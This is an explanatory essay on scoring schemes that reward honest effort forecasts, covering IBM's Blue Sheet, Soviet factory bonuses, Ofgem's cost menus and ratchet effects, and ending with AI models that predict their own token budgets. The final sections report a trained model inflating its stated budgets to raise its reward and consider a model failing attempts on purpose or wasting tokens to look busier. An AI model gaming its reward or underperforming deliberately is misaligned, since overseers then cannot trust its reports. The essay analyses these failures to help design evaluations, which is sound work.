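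For a single yes-or-no question, the instructor has to set aside at least 2c/p of the grade, where c is the effort of working on the question, measured in grade points, and p is the chance that the work reveals the answer. If c is a tenth of the full grade and p is 50%, the minimum is 0.4. A right answer then earns 0.4, "I don't know" earns 0.2 and a wrong answer earns nothing. A student who works earns 0.3 on average, which leaves 0.2 after subtracting 0.1 for effort, the same as saying "I don't know" without trying. Any larger reward makes work worthwhile.

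This uses up marks quickly. If each question is scored separately, only two such questions fit within the full grade, whereas ten would fit if the instructor could see the student working. Hartline and colleagues show that one of two simple rules for scoring the whole set always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result. The first rule adds up the separate scores and keeps the total between the minimum and maximum grade. It suits sets of tasks where the student usually succeeds at many of them, because her total is then fairly predictable. The second rule gives full marks if her answers reach a certain standard and nothing otherwise, which is better when the total is hard to predict. Their result also holds if she does the tasks one at a time and sees how each one goes.

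To choose the tasks and the marks, the instructor has to know how much effort each task takes and how likely that effort is to succeed. In a real class, both vary between students. If a student finds a task harder than the instructor assumed, the marks for it may not be worth the work, and she will skip it. Hartline and colleagues leave this problem open.

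## Can agents be rewarded for reporting difficulty honestly?

An evaluator could ask the agent how much effort a task will take, since the agent often knows this better than anyone. But the answer is unreliable if a higher figure raises the agent's score, as it does for the programmer who doubles her time estimate. The evaluator needs a score that the agent can't raise by exaggerating and that gives the agent no reason to work slowly.

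### Predicting a job you control

Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, worked out which scores meet both conditions. They started from a scheme at IBM, which used a form called the Blue Sheet to record a manager's prediction of the effort a software task would need and the time it actually took. IBM used these figures to score both managers and workers, and recognized the top scorers.

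Call the time a task takes x and the reported prediction r. One simple score for the worker is

score = 2r − x

This rewards fast work, because each extra day of work loses a point. But each extra day in the prediction adds two points. If the programmer expects to need 4 days, she scores 4 points by saying so and 16 by saying 10.

The evaluator could instead penalise the gap between estimated and actual time, with a score of −(x − r)². A high estimate then doesn't raise the programmer's score by itself, but she also controls how long she takes. If she says a four-day job will take 10 days and then spends 10 days on it, she gets the top score of 0 despite wasting six days.

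In the paper's model, the worker tells what she knows to a manager, who makes the official prediction. If the company uses the first score for the worker and the second for the manager, the two can collude. Suppose they predict 6 days for a 4-day job and the worker takes 6. The manager's prediction is perfect and the worker scores 6 instead of 4. Bacon and colleagues saw some evidence of collusion in IBM's data, but they couldn't conclude much because many of the figures were self-reported.

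All the scores that reward both honesty and speed have the form

S = f(x) + G(r) + (x − r)G′(r)

The evaluator chooses the functions f and G, and G′ is the slope of G. G must be convex, meaning that its slope never falls as r rises. S must also not increase as x rises.

An agent does best on average by reporting honestly, because G is convex. For any report r, the last two terms describe the line tangent to G at r. An agent whose expected time is μ receives, on average, the height of that line at μ. A tangent to a convex curve never goes above the curve, so the agent can't average more than G(μ), and it gets that by reporting μ.

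For tasks that take less than 10 days, one such score is

S = −20x + 2xr − r²

Here, f(x) = −20x and G(r) = r². Each extra day of work changes the score by −20 + 2r, which lowers the score for any report r below 10. Suppose the programmer knows that a job will take her 4 days at full speed.

| What she does | Report | Time taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly and works at full speed | 4 | 4 | −64 |
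| Exaggerates and works at full speed | 6 | 4 | −68 |
| Exaggerates and slows down to match | 6 | 6 | −84 |

If she isn't sure how long the job will take, her best report is the average of the times she thinks possible.

Bacon and colleagues assume that the worker cares about her average score and is willing to work at full speed unless slowing down would raise that score. If she prefers to work less hard, the points have to matter enough to her to make up for the extra effort.

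### Honest agents still prefer easy tasks

An honest programmer scores −64 on a 4-day job and −36 on a 2-day job. The manager gets a truthful forecast of each job, but a programmer who can choose will take the shorter one. If the manager compares two programmers by their scores, the one with easier jobs will look better.

No choice of f and G can fix this. To see why, take tasks whose length the agent knows exactly. An honest agent then scores f(x) + G(x). If that has to equal the same number k at every difficulty, then f(x) = k − G(x). The score must not rise with the time taken, which means that f′(x) + G′(r) is never positive. Substituting for f gives

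G′(r) ≤ G′(x)

for every time x and every report r. Swapping the two values gives the opposite inequality, so the slope of G is the same everywhere and G is a straight line. On a straight line, G(r) + (x − r)G′(r) is just G(x), so

S = k − G(x) + G(x) = k

The agent scores k whatever it reports and however long it takes, so it has no incentive to be honest or to work fast.

An evaluator can achieve any two of the three aims by giving up the third. The score −(x − r)² rewards honesty and gives an honest agent 0 on every task of known length, but it doesn't reward speed. The score r − x rewards speed and also gives an honest agent 0 on every task, but each day of exaggeration adds a point. The scores that Bacon and colleagues recommend reward honesty and speed, but they are higher for easy tasks.

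To have all three, the evaluator needs evidence of difficulty from a source other than the agent. If it has its own estimate, m, of how long the job should take this programmer, it can add 20m − m² to her score. The addition doesn't depend on what she reports or how long she takes, so her incentives stay the same. If the estimates are right, it adds 64 points for the 4-day job and 36 for the 2-day job, and she scores 0 on both.

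Any error in m goes into her score. If the evaluator estimates that the 4-day job will take her 5 days, it adds 75 points and she ends up with 11. So she can gain by choosing jobs whose recorded difficulty overstates how hard they are for her, or by making jobs look harder, just as she could if nobody had asked her for a prediction.

The evaluator also can't use her report in place of m. If the evaluator adds 20r − r² to the score, her best report for the 4-day job is 7, which earns her 18 points instead of the 0 she would get for reporting honestly.

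Bacon and colleagues' result covers a company that can't rule out any pattern of completion times in advance, and they note that other scores might work for a company that knows more. They leave open how scores of this type affect the tasks people take on, including whether people would favour predictable ones. People probably would under a squared-error score. An honest agent's average loss would be the variance of the completion time, so routine repairs would score better than research.

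### Splitting a job into pieces

An agent that predicts its own work may also be able to decide what counts as one task. This matters most when scores are negative. Bacon and colleagues point out that a worker might prefer ten hours on a task that scores −2 to one hour on a task that scores −1, because she would have to take on more tasks in the other nine hours and lose more points.

The evaluator can keep scores from going below zero by adding a fixed number to each one, which is 200 points for the example score. But then the programmer gets 136 points for a 4-day job, and 328 points if she calls it two 2-day jobs and predicts each separately. Bacon and colleagues prove that if a score of this kind is never negative, an agent always benefits from splitting a task into two independent parts. They see this as a drawback, since finishing one part gives no information about the other, and the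 extra predictions don't make the forecasts more accurate.

Without the added points, splitting the job loses 8 points, because two 2-day jobs together score −72 and one 4-day job scores −64. The evaluator can control how much people split their work by giving a smaller fixed reward for each prediction. Suppose each half of a job takes either 1 day or 3 days with equal chances. If the halves are independent, splitting still loses 8 points. If they always take equally long, the programmer can predict the second half perfectly after finishing the first, and splitting loses only 7. With a fixed reward of 7.5 points per prediction, splitting then raises the score when the halves are related, where a second prediction is useful, but lowers it when they are independent.

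This leaves most scores negative, so Bacon and colleagues add a bonus for completing the whole task. The bonus works only if the company can tell a finished task from a finished part. In their simulations of three-part tasks, workers split more when the parts were more closely related and when the fixed reward was higher, and they split everything when that reward was high enough.

Letting people update their predictions creates more ways to game the score. If the score averages all of someone's predictions for a task, she can submit many of them just before she finishes. If the company asks for predictions at regular intervals, she may slow down to fit in another accurate one. Bacon and colleagues leave this problem unsolved.

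### Letting the agent choose its contract

An evaluator can offer several contracts designed so that agents in different circumstances choose different ones, instead of asking for a number and scoring it. The Soviet Union began introducing a factory bonus scheme of this kind in 1971. Under a fixed target, a manager gained by persuading planners that the factory could produce very little. Weitzman explains in *The new Soviet incentive model* how the new scheme tried to stop this.

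The planners proposed a tentative target and a tentative bonus, and the factory then chose its own target. The bonus depended on three coefficients. The factory gained β for each unit by which it raised its target, gained α for each unit it produced beyond that target, and lost γ for each unit it fell short:

planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (chosen target − tentative target)

final bonus = planned bonus + α × surplus − γ × shortfall

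Agents earn the most by reporting honestly only if α < β < γ. Soviet rules set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above β.

Suppose α is 0.7, β is 1 and γ is 1.3, and the planners propose a target of 100 with a bonus of 50. A factory that knows it can make 120 units gets a bonus of 70 if it chooses a target of 120. It gets 64 if it chooses 100 and beats the target by 20, or if it chooses 140 and falls short by 20.

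When output is uncertain, the best target is one that the factory has a probability of

(γ − β) / (γ − α)

of reaching. With these coefficients that is 50%. If the planners raised γ to 1.9, the factory would choose a target that it had a 75% chance of reaching. Weitzman recommends a high γ for factories that make basic materials, because a shortfall there disrupts everyone who uses them. Managers who dislike risk will choose lower targets than the formula implies.

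The scheme gets honest targets from the factories but doesn't make the bonuses fair. A factory that can make only 100 units because its machines are old gets a bonus of 50, while a factory with new machines gets 70 for the same effort. To correct this, the planners would have to know about the machines and propose a lower target for the first factory.

Weitzman thought the scheme clever but wanted to see how it worked in practice. There were already reports of factories that had trouble understanding it.

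Gonik devised a similar plan for IBM's sales staff in Brazil and reported in 1978 that it succeeded. Each salesperson forecast their own sales, and their pay depended on both the forecast and the result. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) compared this kind of plan with a menu of simpler contracts, each with a fixed salary and a commission. One contract might pay 40 plus 20% of sales, and another 10 plus 50%. Both pay the same when sales are 100, so a salesperson who expects to sell more chooses the second, and the company learns that the market is good.

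In Chen's numerical tests, the company made more profit with the simpler menu, apparently because Gonik's plan can't get different amounts of effort in different markets. A company may want effort to vary in order to make lying less attractive. If a good market adds 20 to sales without any effort, a salesperson who pretends that the market is poor earns an extra 10 from it at a 50% commission, but only 4 at 20%. By offering a low commission in poor markets, the company can pay less for honest reports, though it also gets less effort there. Chen's model has one salesperson and two possible market conditions, so it doesn't show that IBM should have changed its plan.

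### Cost forecasts in British energy regulation

Weitzman suggested using the Soviet formula in government contracts so that builders would reveal at the start what they expected a project to cost. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, limits what the owners of gas pipes and power lines may charge. The limit depends partly on the companies' own cost forecasts, which gives them a reason to forecast high, so Ofgem has tried using a menu to encourage honest forecasts.

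Under the Information Quality Incentive, Ofgem set a benchmark for each company's costs. According to the trade magazine Utility Week, the benchmark gave more weight to Ofgem's view than to the company's, and the gap between the benchmark and the company's forecast determined the sharing factor, the share of any underspending the company could keep. The scheme also included an upfront reward or penalty, according to *British Gas Trading Limited*, a decision by the competition authority on an appeal.

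A made-up menu shows how these parts can reward honesty. The benchmark is £100 million, and the company keeps a share of any saving against its own forecast and bears the same share of any overrun.

| Company's forecast | Upfront charge | Company's share | Result if costs are £100 million | Result if costs are £120 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | None | 50% | £0 | −£10 million |
| £120 million | £9 million | 40% | −£1 million | −£9 million |

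A company does best by reporting the costs it expects, whether they are £100 million or £120 million. As with the programmer's scores, the menu works because each row is a straight line that touches a convex curve.

However, a company that exaggerates its costs by £20 million loses only £1 million in this example, and that assumes the benchmark doesn't change. If the high forecast persuades Ofgem to raise the benchmark to £105 million, and the rest of the menu follows the same pattern, the company gains about £1.6 million by exaggerating. A menu can allow for a known link between forecast and benchmark, but this is hard to do when the link depends on whether the company can persuade the regulator.

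The results disappointed Ofgem. In a workshop presentation, Ofgem (2018) observed that companies' forecasts in three sectors had been systematically higher than what they were now expected to spend. Better management could explain part of the difference, but companies may also have forecast more than they expected to spend, and the figures would look the same either way. Ofgem then reassessed the incentive, and Utility Week reported that the regulator planned to drop it from the next round of price limits.

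Ofgem now has a Business Plan Incentive, which relies more on the regulator's judgement of each plan. Oxera (2025), an economics consultancy, describes it as a reward for high-quality, credible and efficient plans. According to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, six of eight companies received a reward in the latest round, and Ofgem allowed 85% of the basic spending that companies had asked for. The companies may have padded their requests, or Ofgem may have been too strict. A company that expects a 15% cut has to ask for about £118 million to get £100 million, so routine cuts can encourage padding.

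### When good results raise the next target

A score that rewards honesty this year can still discourage it if the evaluator uses the agent's report to set next year's target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet planners partly based new targets on past output, so a factory that did unusually well could expect a harder target the following year.

Suppose the manager of the factory that can make 120 units counts the effort of making the last 20 as a loss of 10. If the tentative target stays at 100, working to capacity is worth 60 a year after subtracting the effort, and holding output at 100 is worth 50. But if the planners raise the tentative target to 120 after the first year and leave the tentative bonus at 50, working to capacity is worth 60 in the first year and only 40 in each later year. After two years the totals are equal, and in each later year working to capacity is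 worth 10 less than holding back.

The 1971 scheme was supposed to fix targets and coefficients for five years at a time. Over such a plan, working to capacity would be worth 300 to this manager, compared with 250 for holding back. Weitzman thought this made the problem much less acute but didn't remove it, because the next plan could still reflect past output. The rules also had vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations.

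Weitzman notes that the ratchet may also tempt a factory with an impossibly high target to fail badly in the hope of getting a lower one next time. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues question the usual view that managers facing a ratchet always hold back output.

A difficulty correction creates its own ratchet effect if the evaluator bases its estimates on the agent's past results. Suppose the programmer learns to do her 4-day job in 3 days. She scores −51 before the correction, and the evaluator still adds 64 points, so she gains 13. Next time the evaluator expects 3 days and adds only 51, so she gains nothing. She gets credit only once for a permanent improvement. The evaluator can avoid this by using other people's times on the same job, as relative scores do, but those may not reflect how hard the job is for her.

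Jensen (2003) would abolish targets and pay people linearly for results, which gives them no reason to lie about what they can do. Jensen admits that evidence on the costs of target systems isn't extensive, but believes that solving their problems could sometimes raise productivity by 50–100%. Weitzman had considered the same idea and objected that planners need to know in advance who will produce what. An evaluator that doesn't need forecasts could use linear pay, as long as the agents trust it not to change the rate later. But even under linear pay, a programmer who loses 20 points for each day a job takes still has a reason to look for short jobs.

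### AI models that set their own token budgets

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models that reason before they answer tend to use more tokens on harder questions, so the length of an answer is a rough guide to how hard the question was for the model. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate, before answering, how many tokens it would need, and rewarded it for staying close to that estimate. They wanted to shorten answers and tell users how long they would have to wait, but their experiment also shows what happens when training rewards a model for meeting its own estimate.

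The length part of the reward ran from 0.5 to 1 for a correct answer and from −0.5 to 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's length differed from the stated budget by more than a tolerance α, as a share of the budget, the model got the minimum. To encourage short answers, the reward for correct ones was highest at the bottom of the allowed range, where

length = (1 − α) × budget

A model can reach that point by writing less or by stating a bigger budget. When α is 0.5, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns a reward of 0.75 if the model stated a budget of 500 tokens, and the full reward of 1 if it stated 1,000.

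When Li and colleagues kept α at 0.5, the model learned to make its budget and length match, then began to inflate the budget. They call this reward hacking, and they used two measures to counter it.

One was a cap based on the original model's answers, from before this training. If the original model had answered a question correctly, any budget longer than that answer lowered the score by 0.4. Suppose the original model had used 800 tokens and the trained model answers correctly in 500. With the cap, a budget of 1,000 scores only 0.6, but a budget of 800 still scores 0.98, so the cap limits padding without making an honest budget the best choice. The cap also didn't apply to questions the original model had got wrong, which probably included most of the hardest ones.

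The other measure was to tighten the tolerance, α, steadily from 6 to 0.1 during training. With α at 0.1, the best budget for a correct answer of 500 tokens is about 556, so the model gains nothing by padding the budget by more than 11%. Starting with a tight tolerance worked badly, because the budget quickly collapsed to the length the model was already writing. With α fixed at 0.2, the model solved 10% of the problems in AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, compared with 21% under the gradual schedule.

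The reward had another bias that would matter if anyone used these budgets to measure difficulty. For wrong answers, it was highest at the top of the allowed range, to encourage the model to think longer. With α at 0.5, a model that expects to fail after 500 tokens does best to state a budget of 333. The reward therefore favors higher budgets on questions the model expects to get right and lower budgets on questions it expects to get wrong. The stated budgets still rose with the difficulty of the mathematics, so they contained some information about difficulty.

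The method worked well for shortening answers. On AIME 2025, Li and colleagues' smaller model used 70% fewer tokens than before, and its accuracy fell only from 22.2% to 21.1%, or by one answer in 90. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, its accuracy rose from 73% to 84% while its answers shrank by more than half. But the GSM8K gains can't be attributed to the budget, because training that rewarded only the right format and a correct answer did equally well there. The budget helped mainly on the harder problems.

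In one version, at least 95% of answers on two mathematics tests came within 50% of the stated budget, while the share was 71% to 80% in versions that started from different training examples. These figures measure how well the model kept to its budget, not how honest the budget was, because a model can meet a padded budget by writing more.

### Taking the budget out of the model's hands

If someone else sets the budget, the model can't pad it. *BudgetThinker* (2025) rewards a model for answering correctly and for keeping its output close to a given length. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often went well over a limit stated in its instructions. Models trained on an arithmetic task controlled their length better but were less accurate than the original.

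*CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does not use a stated budget. It has the model attempt each question 16 times and uses the solve rate to measure difficulty. Long correct answers earn less reward on easy questions and up to 20% more on hard ones. The largest reported token savings were on easy questions. With a mid-sized model, the method used 16% fewer tokens on average than ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy.

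A model could make a question look harder by failing some attempts on purpose, but it would lose more than it gained. If it can solve a question in 4 of 16 attempts and deliberately fails one of those four, it loses a full point for that answer and gains at most 0.15 in bonuses on the other three. A solve rate is therefore much harder to manipulate than a stated budget.

Wu and colleagues also tried giving the length bonus to wrong answers on hard questions. The model wrote much longer answers but got no more of them right. SelfBudgeter's extra reward for long wrong answers carries a similar risk, although its tolerance limits how far the length can differ from the budget.

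Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, have trouble predicting their own token use even when they have nothing to gain from a false figure. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how many tokens they would use on real coding problems. The predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model tended to guess too low. Like Claude's estimates of human working time, these predictions look biased but not strategic. An evaluator who saw a similar gap in a scored test could easily mistake it for gaming, or could miss some padding because the underestimate offset it.

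Even an exact prediction of token use would be an imperfect measure of difficulty. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the attempt that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest. Bai and colleagues also compared token use with experts' ratings of how long each problem would take a professional. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

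Some of this uncertainty disappears once the agent starts the task. *TokenCast* (2026) considers how to forecast an agent's total token use before a task and its remaining use during the task, which could help users plan their spending. But if an evaluator gave credit for updated forecasts, it would face the problem Bacon and colleagues left open, since an agent can make its easiest forecasts just before it finishes. And a forecaster trained on an agent's past token use would create another ratchet, because the agent could waste tokens now to make later tasks look harder.

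A fixed token limit for the whole job gives an agent a reason not to waste tokens on any one part. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* uses instructions that set such a limit.

In that 2026 paper, the agent must state how many tokens its next step will use and then keep to that number. Everything it writes counts towards its total token budget, so if it inflates an estimate and writes extra tokens to match, it has fewer left for the rest of the task.

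Current models don't manage a shared budget well. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave models six problems to solve within one budget. On average, they solved 1.16 fewer problems than the best division of that budget would have allowed, based on their results when they took the problems one at a time. That comparison uses hindsight, so no model could be expected to close the whole gap. But accuracy was also lower on the last problem than on the first in all 12 combinations of model and budget pressure, even though the problems were in random order. The models ran out of tokens more often towards the end, which suggests that they had used too many on the earlier problems.
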